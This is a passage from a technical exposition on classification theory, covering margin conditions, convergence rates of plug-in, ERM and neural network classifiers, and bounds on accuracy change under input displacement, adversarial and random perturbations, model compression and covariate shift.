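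A rough calculation shows how the margin condition helps. Suppose a candidate h disagrees with the Bayes rule h* on a share q of inputs and has excess risk E. The two differ on only about qn of the n training examples, so chance moves the difference between their training error rates by about √(q/n). ERM will choose h over h* only if this fluctuation is at least about as large as E. Under the margin condition, q is at most a constant times E^(α/(1+α)), so the fluctuation is smaller for candidates with a small excess risk. Solving E ≈ √(q/n) with q at this bound gives E ≈ n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)).

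In a richer class, some candidate is likely to be unusually lucky on the sample. The largest fluctuation at disagreement q is then about q^((1−ρ)/2)/√n, and the same calculation leads to the rate that Tsybakov proved for ρ between 0 and 1:

excess risk ≤ constant · n^(−(1+α)/(2+α+αρ)).

For α = 0 this is n^(−1/2) whatever ρ is, and it approaches n^(−1) when α is large and ρ is small.

The table compares the two rates. The plug-in columns assume β = 1 and d = 2. The ERM columns assume ρ = 1/2, which is typical when the boundary is a twice-differentiable curve in the plane. If the excess risk follows a rate with exponent r exactly, halving the excess risk takes 2^(1/r) times as much data.

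| α | Plug-in exponent | Data needed to halve the excess risk | ERM exponent | Data needed to halve the excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 16 times | 0.50 | 4 times |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 6.3 times | 0.55 | 3.6 times |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 times | 0.57 | 3.4 times |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.5 times | 0.60 | 3.2 times |
| ∞ | exponential | a fixed number of extra examples | 0.67 | 2.8 times |

At α = 0 the plug-in rate is always slower than n^(−1/2), but Audibert and Tsybakov disagree with the many who took this as evidence that plug-in classifiers are inferior to ERM. The two rates hold for different sets of distributions, since η can be smooth when the boundary is rough, and vice versa. The columns of the table therefore compare the effects of the assumptions, not the quality of the methods. A hybrid that applies ERM to a grid of plug-in rules attains the minimax rate for smooth η without any density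 assumption.

The margin condition speeds up learning less in high dimensions than readers may infer from the table. If η is at least Lipschitz and crosses 1/2 inside the support, α can be at most 1 under the strong density assumption. The plug-in exponent is then at most 2β/(2β+d), twice its value without a margin condition. For β = 1 and d = 100, this is about 0.02, and halving the excess risk would take 2^51 times as much data.

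### Removing a logarithm for VC classes

Many classes used in theoretical work are simpler than any class with ρ > 0. The VC dimension V of a class is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in all 2^V ways. Thresholds on a line that predict 1 to the right have V = 1, and linear classifiers on d coordinates have V = d + 1.

Massart and Nédélec showed in 2006 that, when h* belongs to the class, ERM has an excess risk of at most a constant times

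((V/n) · log(n/V))^((1+α)/(2+α)).

The best known lower bound was the same without the logarithm, and nobody knew for twenty years which of the two was right. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning under Tsybakov Noise*, settle the question with an algorithm that matches the lower bound. With probability at least 1 − p, its excess risk is at most

constant · ((V + log(1/p))/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)),

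provided that n is large enough. The constant depends on α and C.

The proof also splits the inputs by noise level. The noisiest region consists roughly of the inputs with η within (V/n)^(1/(2+α)) of 1/2. The margin condition makes this region so small that ordinary ERM is good enough there. Where η is further from 1/2 by a factor of log(n/V), ERM's error would still have an extra logarithmic factor, but this is offset because the error there is smaller by the same factor. About log log(n/V) regions lie in between, and the noise level changes by a factor of two from one to the next, which keeps the total error at the optimal order.

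Since the learner doesn't know η, the algorithm finds the noisy inputs indirectly. It looks for pairs of classifiers that make almost the same number of mistakes but disagree on many inputs, and puts those inputs in the noisier region. It then returns a member of the class that does nearly as well as ERM on every region. This is somewhat surprising, because without label noise, no method that always returns a member of the class can attain the optimal rate for every VC class.

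The improvement is modest. With n/V = 1,000 and α = 1, the logarithm is about 7 and raises the ERM bound by a factor of less than 4. Because the theorem requires n to be large enough and leaves the constants unspecified, it doesn't establish how much better the new algorithm would do than ERM on a given dataset.

### What it costs to locate a boundary

None of the ERM rates is faster than 1/n, even under a hard margin. For example, suppose the inputs lie on a line and the label switches from 0 to 1 at an unknown threshold, with no noise. The gap between the nearest training examples on either side of the threshold contains, on average, about 2/n of the input distribution. The data don't determine where in this gap the threshold lies, so the learner's error is of order 1/n.

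In more dimensions the boundary is a surface and the gap can be much larger. García and Petersen (2025), in *Minimax learning rates for estimating binary classifiers under margin conditions*, study this problem with noiseless labels. Since η is then 0 or 1 everywhere, Tsybakov's condition holds with α = ∞ and can't distinguish easy problems from hard ones. Their geometric condition instead requires the probability of an input within Euclidean distance ε of the boundary to be at most a constant times ε^γ. A large γ means that few inputs are close to the boundary.

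They assume that the boundary is the graph of a function b, so that the label is 1 when the last coordinate is at least b of the other d − 1. The inputs have a bounded density. For three kinds of b they prove that no learner's worst-case error can fall faster than n^(−r), with the following exponents:

| Boundary function b | Largest possible exponent r | Value for d = 10, γ = 1 | Value for d = 10, γ = 9 |
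|---|---|---|---|
| Hölder continuous, including Lipschitz | γ/(γ + d − 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Convex and Lipschitz | γ/(γ + (d − 1)/2) | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Barron (a bounded first moment of the Fourier transform) | γ/(γ + 2(d − 1)/(d + 1)) | 0.38 | 0.85 |

Earlier work on neural networks under this condition proved only upper bounds, so it was unclear whether a better method could learn faster. For Lipschitz boundaries, the new lower bound matches the upper bound of Kim and colleagues up to logarithms. For Barron boundaries, the known upper bound has exponent γ/(γ+2), and the lower bound's exponent approaches this value as d grows. For rougher boundaries, the upper and lower bounds differ. With Hölder exponent 1/2, d = 10 and γ = 9, for example, the upper bound has exponent 1/3 and the lower bound has exponent 1/2, and the true rate could be anywhere between them.

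The exponents are all below 1 and approach 1 only as γ grows. To show that strong margins are common, García and Petersen plot the class probabilities that a support vector classifier assigns to images of digits, clothing and objects. The separation looks very clear for digits and clothing. But these probabilities are a model's scores. They don't establish a value of γ, which concerns Euclidean distance to the true boundary.

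### Rates faster than 1/n

Before Audibert and Tsybakov's paper, researchers had conjectured that 1/n was the best achievable rate under the margin condition. The plug-in exponent β(1+α)/(2β+d) shows otherwise, since it exceeds 1 whenever

(α − 1)β > d.

The journal article mistakenly gives the inequality as αβ > d. The values α = 1.5, β = 1 and d = 1 satisfy it, but the exponent is only 5/6. The article's preprint, *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2014), gives the correct inequality.

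These "super-fast" rates occur only when there is no boundary to locate, so they don't contradict the argument about the gap. The inequality implies that α · min(1, β) is greater than 1, so η cannot cross 1/2 in the interior of the support. The Bayes rule therefore predicts the same label throughout each connected part of the interior, apart from ties. The learner only has to find out which label is more common in each part, and it has many examples to use for this.

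The preprint also describes when η can touch 1/2 without crossing it. If α · min(1, β) exceeds d, η can't even touch 1/2 in the interior. This condition always holds for super-fast rates with β ≤ 1, since αβ is then greater than d + β. With a smoother η, touching is possible. In the earlier example where η(x) = 1/2 − c‖x‖² on a ball, α is d/2 and β can be as large as we like. For d = 10 and β = 5, the exponent is 1.5. In three dimensions, β has to be greater than 6 for the rate to be faster than 1/n.

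Under a hard margin with distance t₀, the improvement is even greater. The near part disappears for δ = t₀, and the excess risk is at most the probability that η̂(X) is off by more than t₀. The learner no longer needs ever more precise estimates of η. It can keep the window h fixed, small enough for the systematic error to stay below t₀, and average over more and more examples in it. Under the strong density assumption and any degree of Hölder smoothness, this gives

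excess risk ≤ C₄ exp(−C₅ n).

If the learner knows only that there is a hard margin and that the decision region belongs to a VC class, Massart and Nédélec's lower bound shows that the best possible rate in general is of order (log n)/n. Smoothness allows faster rates because it prevents the label probability from jumping across 1/2 in the middle of the data. An empty corridor then separates the two groups of inputs, and the learner can typically draw the boundary anywhere in it.

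### Neural networks under a hard margin

For a long time, the rates proved for neural networks were no faster than 1/n, except for shallow networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where exponential rates were known. In that regime, a very wide network behaves during training like a linear model with fixed features. Outside it, Kim and colleagues had proved a rate with exponent β(1+α)/((2+α)β + d), up to logarithms, which is the minimax exponent without the strong density assumption.

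Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers*, prove rates faster than 1/n for ordinary networks under a hard margin. The network minimises the squared error on the training labels plus a penalty on the size of its weights. Their main assumptions are as follows:

- Training finds an exact global minimum and, if there are several, the one with the smallest weights.
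- Without the penalty, the smallest weights that minimise the training error stay below a fixed limit however large the sample.
- η has s continuous derivatives, if the network uses tanh or sigmoid units. For the more common ReLU units they need a stronger assumption, that networks of limited depth approximate η unusually well on the actual distribution of inputs. They give examples where this holds but leave a full description open.

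A further quantity, r > 1, measures how flat the expected loss is around its minimum. For tanh and sigmoid networks with the usual squared penalty, their bound allows any exponent below

s / (r² d(6d − 1)).

This exponent grows without limit as s increases, so a smooth enough η gives any polynomial rate. An exponential rate is also possible in the special case where the training labels are noisy predictions of a "teacher" network that the trained network can reproduce exactly.

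The theorem requires η to be extremely smooth. For a rate faster than 1/n, η needs more than 22 derivatives when d = 2 and more than 590 when d = 10. Some functions have infinitely many, but the approximation bound behind the theorem contains the factor (3d/2)^s, which is 15^590 when d = 10 and s = 590. The theorem shows that networks can achieve such rates in the limit, but it can't explain how well they do on datasets of realistic size. It also assumes that training finds the global minimum of the loss, which gradient descent may not reach.

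For finite α, the guarantee is weaker than what other methods achieve. The exponent is at most min(1, α/2)/r, so at α = 1 it stays below 1/2 however smooth η is, while the plug-in exponent approaches 1 as η gets smoother. Under a hard margin and the strong density assumption, the local polynomial classifier has an exponential rate even when η has very little smoothness.

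## Displaced inputs: bounding the accuracy change of a fixed classifier

A classifier is fixed after training, but its inputs may still change, as when someone remounts a camera. If few of the original photographs had scores near zero, few predictions can change when every photograph shifts by a few pixels, so accuracy must stay close to what it was.

The model's score g, not the label probability η, determines when a prediction changes, so the relevant boundary mass is F(t) = P(|g(X)| ≤ t), where P is the source distribution. F(t) includes inputs with a score of exactly zero because the slightest movement can flip their predictions.

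### Pairing source and target examples

A coupling pairs each source example (X, Y), which follows P, with a target example (X′, Y′), which follows Q. For the camera, the natural coupling matches two photographs of the same object, but the argument works for any coupling.

The accuracy of the classifier h is Pr(h(X) = Y) on the source and Pr(h(X′) = Y′) on the target. The two can differ only because of pairs in which h is right on one example and wrong on the other. In such a pair, either the prediction or the label must have changed. Therefore

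|accuracy on P − accuracy on Q| ≤ Pr(h(X) ≠ h(X′)) + Pr(Y ≠ Y′).

The accuracy often changes by less than this bound, because some flips correct errors and offset flips that cause them. If every input keeps its label, Pr(Y ≠ Y′) is zero and only flipped predictions can change the accuracy.

### From flipped predictions to boundary mass

When a prediction flips, g(X) and g(X′) are on opposite sides of zero, or one of them is zero. The gap between them is then |g(X)| + |g(X′)|, so

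|g(X)| ≤ |g(X) − g(X′)|.

For the prediction to change, the score has to move at least as far as its original distance from zero. With more than two labels, the same holds if |g(X)| is the gap between the two highest scores and the movement is the largest change in the difference between any two labels' scores.

Now choose any t > 0. If a prediction flips, then either |g(X)| was at most t, or the score moved by more than t. Hence

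Pr(h(X) ≠ h(X′)) ≤ F(t) + Pr(|g(X) − g(X′)| > t).

This inequality holds without a power law. For example, if 3% of source inputs have scores within 0.2 of zero and 1% of scores move by more than 0.2, at most 4% of predictions flip. The bound can use the boundary mass of either the source or the target, because a flip requires both |g(X)| and |g(X′)| to be at most the distance the score moves. The source is more convenient because its scores are available before the shift.

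A power law F(t) ≤ C t^α turns the inequality into a rate. If no score moves by more than Δ, setting t = Δ removes the last term, and

Pr(h(X) ≠ h(X′)) ≤ C Δ^α.

Often there is no such limit, and only an average is known. Suppose that the p-th moment of the movement, E|g(X) − g(X′)|^p, is at most Δ^p. Markov's inequality then bounds the probability of moving by more than t by (Δ/t)^p, which gives

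Pr(h(X) ≠ h(X′)) ≤ C t^α + (Δ/t)^p.

A larger t increases C t^α and decreases (Δ/t)^p. Setting the derivative to zero gives t^(p+α) = pΔ^p/(αC), and substituting this value yields

Pr(h(X) ≠ h(X′)) ≤ K C^(p/(p+α)) Δ^(pα/(p+α)), where K = (1 + α/p)(p/α)^(α/(p+α)).

When the bound uses the average movement, p is 1 and the exponent is α/(1+α). The exponent approaches α as p grows and large movements become rarer. With α = 1, halving a strict limit on the movement halves the bound, but halving the average movement lowers the bound by only 29%.

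If every source score is more than t₀ from zero, then F(t₀) = 0. In that case, score changes of at most t₀ flip no predictions, and an average score change of Δ flips at most a fraction Δ/t₀ of predictions.

### The same translation under three densities

Let the inputs lie between −1 and 1, with score g(x) = x. Negative inputs have label 0 and positive inputs have label 1, so the classifier is 100% accurate on the source. Then every input moves 0.1 to the right and keeps its label. The inputs between −0.1 and 0 cross the boundary and are misclassified.

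| Density of x | α | Accuracy lost, in percentage points | Bound CΔ^α, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1/2 (uniform) | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| \|x\|^(−1/2)/4 | 1/2 | 15.8 | 31.6 |

C is 1 in all three cases. The classifier, the source accuracy and the distance moved are the same, but the largest loss is more than thirty times the smallest. The bound is twice the actual loss because it allows inputs on both sides of the decision boundary to cross it, whereas a translation moves inputs across from only one side.

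Random labels make the accuracy loss much smaller. In the running example, where η(x) = 1/2 + x/2, the same translation also flips 5% of predictions, but accuracy falls by only 0.25 percentage points, because the classifier's accuracy on the inputs that crossed the decision boundary drops only from 52.5% to 47.5%.

This suggests a better bound for classifiers whose scores are near zero only where the labels are close to coin tosses. Suppose that |2η(x) − 1| ≤ M|g(x)| for some constant M, with η taken under the source, and that the movement of an input does not depend on its label. A flip at x changes the probability of a correct prediction by |2η(x) − 1|. This is at most M|g(x)|, which in turn is at most M times the movement of the score. Averaging over all pairs gives

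|accuracy on P − accuracy on Q| ≤ M E|g(X) − g(X′)|.

The bound is linear in the average movement and needs no margin condition. If no score moves by more than Δ, we can also use the boundary mass to bound the change in accuracy by M C Δ^(1+α). In the running example M = C = 1, so a translation of 0.1 can lower accuracy by at most one percentage point.

The extra assumption concerns η, so a histogram of scores can't verify it. It fails in the table above, where the labels are certain right up to the boundary. It also doesn't help against an adversary that sees the labels.

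### From input distance to score distance

People usually describe a shift by how far the inputs move. A Lipschitz constant converts this into a bound on how far the scores move. If |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs and no input moves by more than r, at most a fraction C(Lr)^α of predictions flip. If inputs instead move by w on average, the bound is of order (Lw)^(α/(1+α)). Rescaling the score doesn't change these bounds, since multiplying g by 10 multiplies L by 10 and divides C by 10^α.

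The Wasserstein distance between the two input distributions is the smallest average movement that turns one into the other, but it ignores changes in the labels. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) and *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) therefore use the distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels, and set the distance between examples with different labels to infinity. A transport plan with a finite average distance then never changes a label, and such a plan exists only if source and target have the same share of each label. Kumar and colleagues call this a covariate shift, but it is a displacement because each example keeps its label.

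A more serious difficulty is that L can be extremely large for a deep network, as Kumar and colleagues note, which makes the bound useless. One solution is to replace |g(x)| with dist(x), the distance from x to the nearest input that gets a different prediction. A flip requires dist(X) ≤ ‖X − X′‖, so the same argument holds without a Lipschitz constant. The resulting bound is at least as tight, because |g(x)| ≤ L dist(x).

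The exact distance is hard to compute for a neural network. In *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport*, Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues (2021) use an approximation proposed by Elsayed and colleagues, which divides the score by the length of its gradient. This is exact if the score is linear but can be too large or too small if the score is curved, so a bound based on it is only an estimate.

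### The worst shift for a given average movement

The exponent α/(1+α) is not an artefact of the proof. If the density is again uniform, the labels switch at zero, and inputs may move by 0.01 on average, the bound with C = α = p = 1 is 2√0.01, or 20 percentage points.

Moving every input 0.01 to the right lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. If instead only the inputs between 0 and 0.2 move, each to a position just below 0, accuracy falls by 10 percentage points. These inputs are 10% of the total and move 0.1 on average, so the average movement over all inputs is still 0.01.

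Moving inputs from both sides of the boundary lowers accuracy further. If every input within 0.141 of the boundary crosses it, the average movement is again 0.01, and accuracy falls by 14.1 points. This is the largest drop possible with that average movement, because flipping a share q of the predictions requires an average movement of at least q²/2, which is achieved by flipping those closest to the boundary. Setting q²/2 = 0.01 gives q = 0.141.

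The same calculation works for any α and p. If F(t) ≤ C t^α, the cheapest share q of flips requires a p-th moment of at least q^(1+p/α) / [(1 + p/α) C^(p/α)]. Solving for q gives

Pr(h(X) ≠ h(X′)) ≤ (1 + p/α)^(α/(p+α)) C^(p/(p+α)) Δ^(pα/(p+α)).

The exponent is the same as before, and the constant is smaller by a factor of at most 1.45. The argument is essentially the one that linked disagreements with the Bayes rule to excess risk, with score movement in place of excess risk.

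Adversarial classification often aims to minimise the probability that an input lies within some fixed distance of an error. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) instead minimises the worst-case error rate over all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the data. Le and colleagues explain that, on a finite dataset, finding this worst case is a fractional knapsack problem. When the average movement is limited, the solution is to sort the correctly classified examples by their distance to the nearest error and move the closest ones first until the limit is reached.

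Le and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks. Their method searches for misclassified inputs near each image, then uses linear programming to choose which images to move. The table gives their results for one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and one on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They measured movement by the largest change to any colour value, with values scaled from 0 to 1. The column for the uniform example follows from the formula above.

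| What the limit applies to | Uniform example, limit 0.01 | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | ImageNet, limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No movement | 100% | 84.59% | 52.92% |
| The movement of each input | 99.0% | 55.54% | 25.26% |
| The root mean square movement (p = 2) | 93.3% | 25.19% | 2.65% |
| The average movement (p = 1) | 85.9% | 12.89% | 0.00% |

For the networks, these are the lowest accuracies that any tested attack achieved. The true worst case may be lower, because an attack can miss a nearby error. Limiting the average displacement protects accuracy much less than applying the same limit to each input, because images that are already misclassified or far from the boundary can stay where they are, letting the others move farther.

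The worst case may poorly predict what happens in practice. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022), in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, measured Wasserstein distances in the feature space of image classifiers trained to work on unfamiliar kinds of images. They defined one unit of distance as the shift that moves every source example to the nearest misclassified point, so a shift of size 1 can reduce accuracy to zero. At a distance of 1.2, one method's accuracy on different unseen types of images ranged from 75% to 90%. The distance therefore doesn't predict how much accuracy will drop in a particular case, or even whether the drop will be large.

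### Why accuracy needs a margin condition and Lipschitz losses do not

Suppose a loss changes by at most a constant B per unit of movement. The losses of the two examples in a pair then differ by at most B times the distance between them. Averaging over the best coupling bounds the change in expected loss by B times the Wasserstein distance, regardless of the boundary mass.

*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a decision that minimises the average loss on a source sample. It bounds the decision's excess loss on the target by a Lipschitz constant times the Wasserstein distance, plus a residual term, and gives an example in which the loss grows linearly with the distance.

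Accuracy corresponds to the zero–one loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for an error. This loss jumps at the boundary, so no finite B exists. If every source score were 0.001, moving the scores by slightly more than 0.001 could reduce accuracy from 100% to zero. The margin condition excludes this case by limiting how many inputs can be so close to the boundary.

Another way to deal with the jump is to replace it with a slope. Let m be the score counted towards the correct label, so that m = g(X) if Y = 1 and m = −g(X) if Y = 0. The ramp loss is 1 when m is zero or negative, falls in a straight line to 0 at m = γ, and stays there. It is never smaller than the zero–one loss, and it changes by at most 1/γ per unit of score. If labels stay attached and the average score movement is Δ, then

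error rate on Q ≤ average ramp loss on P + Δ/γ ≤ P(m ≤ γ) + Δ/γ.

The probability P(m ≤ γ), known as the margin loss, exceeds the source error rate by at most F(γ). The error rate therefore rises by at most F(γ) + Δ/γ, which is the earlier bound for p = 1 with t = γ. Using the average ramp loss directly, instead of bounding it by the margin loss, gives a tighter bound. In the uniform example the average ramp loss is γ/2, and the smallest value of γ/2 + Δ/γ is √(2Δ), which equals the true worst case (14.1 points for Δ = 0.01).

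Chuang and colleagues use the margin loss to study the gap between a classifier's performance on its training sample and on the population the sample was drawn from. They bound the population error by the margin loss on the training sample, plus a term for chance, plus L/γ times the expected Wasserstein distance between two independent samples of the same class. This distance is measured in the network's feature space and is small when the features of each class cluster tightly. Although the bound has the same kinds of terms as a bound for distribution shift, it gives no guarantee for a shifted target.

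A certified bound on a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, can be a very poor guide to accuracy. A model that assigns a probability of 0.501 to the correct one of two labels on every input is 100% accurate and has a cross-entropy of 0.691. A model that assigns 0.499 to the correct label on 99% of inputs and almost 1 on the rest has a lower cross-entropy, about 0.688, but is only 1% accurate.

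Le and colleagues prove that worst-case cross-entropy has the same problem at every positive Wasserstein budget. A model with a worst-case error rate of almost 100% can have a lower worst-case loss than a model whose worst-case error rate is zero. The only losses that always rank models by their worst-case error rate are positive multiples of the zero–one loss, plus a constant that may depend on the label. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks for which the estimated worst-case cross-entropy and the estimated worst-case error rate gave opposite rankings.

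### Smoothing the classifier with noise

The certificate that Kumar and colleagues published in 2022 needs neither a margin condition nor a Lipschitz constant for the network. They change the classifier so that it adds random noise to each input before making a prediction. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the noisy versions of two nearby inputs have nearly the same distribution. If the inputs are a distance s apart, the probability of a correct prediction differs between them by at most

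ψ(s) = erf( s / (2√2 σ) ),

where erf is the error function. Since ψ is concave, the average of ψ over all pairs is at most ψ of the average distance. An average input movement of w, with labels attached, therefore changes the accuracy of the noisy classifier by at most ψ(w). For small w this is about 0.4w/σ, which is linear.

Inputs near the boundary still reduce accuracy with the noise. In the uniform example with σ = 0.1, the noise moves some source inputs across zero and lowers source accuracy from 100% to 96%. For w = 0.01, ψ(w) limits the further drop to four points, so target accuracy is at least 92%. Without noise, target accuracy could be as low as 85.9%.

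The two losses add up to about 0.4(σ + w/σ), since more noise lowers the source accuracy and less noise weakens the certificate. The sum is smallest at σ = √w, where it is 0.8√w. The bound is still proportional to √w, as before, but with a smaller constant. Part of the loss that the boundary mass would have caused on the target is now a guaranteed loss on the source.

The noise need not apply to individual pixels, which is a practical advantage. Kumar and colleagues also added it to the parameters of colour, hue, brightness and saturation changes on CIFAR-10. They measured the size of a shift by the same parameters, so a lighting change that alters every pixel can count as a small shift.

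### Adversarial and random perturbations

An adversary that can move each input by up to r can flip every prediction for which dist(x) is less than r, and none for which it is greater. The boundary mass in terms of dist(x) is therefore exactly the share of predictions it can flip. An adversary that sees the labels will move only inputs that the classifier gets right. In the running example with r = 0.1, this lowers accuracy by 5.25 points. If every input within 0.1 of the boundary crossed it regardless of its label, accuracy would fall by half a point, because many errors would become correct predictions.

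In high dimensions, random noise flips far fewer predictions than an adversarial change of the same length. For a linear score, only the component of the movement perpendicular to the boundary matters. An adversary moves the input entirely in that direction, while a random movement in d dimensions typically has a perpendicular component of only 1/√d of its length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so random noise moves a linear score about 55 times less than an adversarial change of the same length. With α = 1, it flips roughly 55 times fewer predictions. The Lipschitz constant does not reflect this difference because it is determined by the worst direction.

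*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) shows that, for d-dimensional inputs, noise in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the distance to the boundary before the prediction changes. The result also holds for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary curves only slightly. An adversary restricted to a random m-dimensional subspace must move the input about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. If m is 1% of d, this is only about ten times the minimum.

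Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, bound the probability of a flip directly. If an input lies at a distance ε from a flat boundary and the noise is uniform in a ball of radius δ ≥ ε, then

Pr(flip) ≤ ½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2).

They also trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In the median pair, a gradient-based attack could change the prediction for about 90% of test images. For each of these images, they then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the size of the smallest successful attack. When the radius was twice that size, only 0.17% of the images had their prediction changed by any of the 2,000 perturbations. The share rose to 2.6% at five times the size and 41% at ten times.

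These experiments support the qualitative claim, but the flat-boundary formula greatly underestimates the flip probability for these networks. With d = 3,072 and noise ten times the distance to the boundary, it gives a probability of at most one in ten million, so 2,000 attempts should almost never succeed, yet they succeeded for 41% of the vulnerable images. Either the boundary bends around those images, or the attack missed errors much closer to them.

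A classifier can therefore pass a test with random noise even if an adversary could flip its predictions on most inputs with small changes. Sutton and colleagues found that training with random noise barely reduced vulnerability to attacks and considerably lowered accuracy. They also constructed an exception, in which the typical distance to the boundary shrinks to zero as the dimension grows and the probability that random noise flips a prediction does not vanish.

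### When the model changes instead of the data

The argument about flips uses only the change in the score, so it also applies when the inputs stay the same and the model changes. Let g be the original score and ĝ the score after someone retrains or compresses the model. Their predictions can differ at X only if |g(X)| ≤ |ĝ(X) − g(X)|. For every t > 0,

Pr(predictions differ) ≤ F(t) + Pr(|ĝ(X) − g(X)| > t).

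If compression changes no score by more than 0.05, at most a share F(0.05) of predictions can change, so accuracy changes by at most F(0.05). Computing this bound requires the boundary mass of only one of the two models.

*Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry* (Huang, 2025) applies the argument to linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal features to find out what information they contain. Huang's probe uses only the k directions in which the features have the largest average squared size, which are the leading eigenvectors of the features' second-moment matrix. Because this matrix has to be estimated from a sample, the directions are slightly wrong, and this changes the probe's score.

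Three quantities determine by how much. D is the largest error that the estimated matrix makes in any direction, measured by the operator norm. The eigengap G is the difference between the k-th and the (k+1)-th eigenvalue, and R is the maximum length of a feature vector. A standard result, the Davis–Kahan theorem, bounds the angle between the true and the estimated subspace in terms of D/G. From this Huang derives that no score changes by more than (1 + √2)R · min(1, D/G). If the original probe's score satisfies the power law with C and α, the two probes disagree with probability at most

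C [ (1 + √2) R · min(1, D/G) ]^α.

Huang calls the power law a Tsybakov margin condition, but it applies to the score of the best linear probe in the subspace, not to η. The bound therefore limits how often the estimated probe disagrees with the best one, which may be far from the Bayes rule. Since D shrinks roughly as 1/√n with sample size n, the bound falls as n^(−α/2), apart from logarithmic factors.

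The bound does not support Huang's proposed rule that the probe is stable if D is smaller than G. The score never exceeds R in absolute value, so F(R) = 1 and C R^α must be at least 1. The bound is then at least [(1 + √2)D/G]^α, which is below 1 only if D/G is less than about 0.41. For α = 1 and C R = 1, limiting disagreement to 5% would require D to be about 2% of the eigengap. The constant is also slightly too small, though this doesn't affect the exponent. An error of 0.4 times the eigengap can rotate the subspace by an angle with a sine of 0.45, but Huang's version of the Davis–Kahan bound gives at most 0.4. Huang's experiments use only synthetic data, with Gaussian and heavy-tailed distributions and samples of 100 to 1,000, so how tight the bound is for the features of real networks remains open.

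## Reweighted inputs: what boundary mass on the source leaves open

Under covariate shift, none of a fixed classifier's predictions flip. Its accuracy can still change, because it does better on some inputs than on others and the target distribution contains them in different proportions.

Let a(x) be the probability that the prediction of the classifier h at x is right, which is the same under P and Q. Let w(x) be the density ratio. Since w averages 1 over the source,

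accuracy on Q − accuracy on P = E_P[(w(X) − 1) a(X)] = Cov_P(w(X), a(X)).

Accuracy falls when the target distribution puts more weight on inputs where the classifier is less accurate. The Bayes classifier's accuracy at x is a(x) = 1/2 + |η(x) − 1/2|, which is lowest near the decision boundary. Any other classifier can also be inaccurate far from the boundary.

### How the condition carries over to the target

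If w(x) is at most B everywhere, any set of inputs is at most B times as likely under Q as under P. Writing F_P and F_Q for the boundary mass on source and target, this gives

F_Q(t) ≤ B F_P(t) ≤ B C t^α.

The exponent stays the same and the constant is multiplied by B. The inequality holds whether F measures closeness by η or by the score g, since neither function changes. Also, w has to be bounded only near the boundary. For example, if the source is a standard Gaussian, the target is the same Gaussian shifted to mean 1, and the boundary is at 0, then w(x) = e^(x − 1/2) is unbounded overall but stays below 0.68 within 0.1 of the boundary.

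Suppose instead that only the second moment is bounded, with E_P[w²] ≤ M². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

F_Q(t) ≤ √(E_P[w²]) · √(F_P(t)) ≤ M √C t^(α/2).

The guaranteed exponent is half the original, and in general no better guarantee is possible. In the running example, where α = 1, take w(x) = 0.6|x|^(−0.4). Its second moment is 1.8, and F_Q(t) = (2t)^0.6, so the exponent drops from 1 to 0.6. Choosing a power of |x| closer to −1/2 brings the exponent as close to 1/2 as we like.

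*Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) studies an intermediate condition, under which the probability that w exceeds u on the source falls exponentially in u. Splitting the inputs at a suitable u shows that F_Q(t) is then at most of order F_P(t) · log(1/F_P(t)) for small t, so the target's bound is larger only by a logarithmic factor. Two gamma distributions with the same rate satisfy the condition if the target's shape parameter exceeds the source's by at most 1. A Gaussian whose mean shifts while its variance stays the same violates it, but all moments of w are still finite, so Hölder's inequality preserves every exponent below α.

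Without any such limit, almost all target inputs may lie on or very near the boundary. If every target input in the running example is at x = 0.001, the label probability is always 50.05%, and having F_P(t) = 2t on the source does not prevent this.

### A fall in accuracy with no excess risk

Reweighting can lower the accuracy of the Bayes rule while its excess risk stays zero, as the earlier target on [−0.2, 0.2] showed. If the target in the running example is uniform on the narrower interval [−0.1, 0.1], the density ratio is 10 inside the interval and 0 outside, and accuracy falls from 75% on the source to 52.5% on the target.

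No other reweighting with a density ratio of at most 10 is worse for this rule. The worst target always puts its whole weight on the share 1/B of source inputs with η closest to 1/2. If ties have probability zero, the margin condition therefore guarantees

best possible accuracy on Q ≥ 1/2 + (α/(1+α)) (BC)^(−1/α).

For B = 10, α = 1 and C = 2, this is exactly 52.5%. The square-root η from earlier (α = 2, C = 4) gives 60.5%, and the cubic η (α = 1/3) gives only 50.01%. Under a hard margin, it is at least 1/2 + t₀ for every B.

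A bounded density ratio also limits the excess risk of any fixed classifier. Since excess risk is the average of a nonnegative quantity, its value on Q is at most B times its value on P. A classifier that is nearly optimal on the source therefore stays fairly close to optimal on the target, but the bound is not reassuring for a classifier with a larger excess risk on the source.

### A confident error far from the boundary

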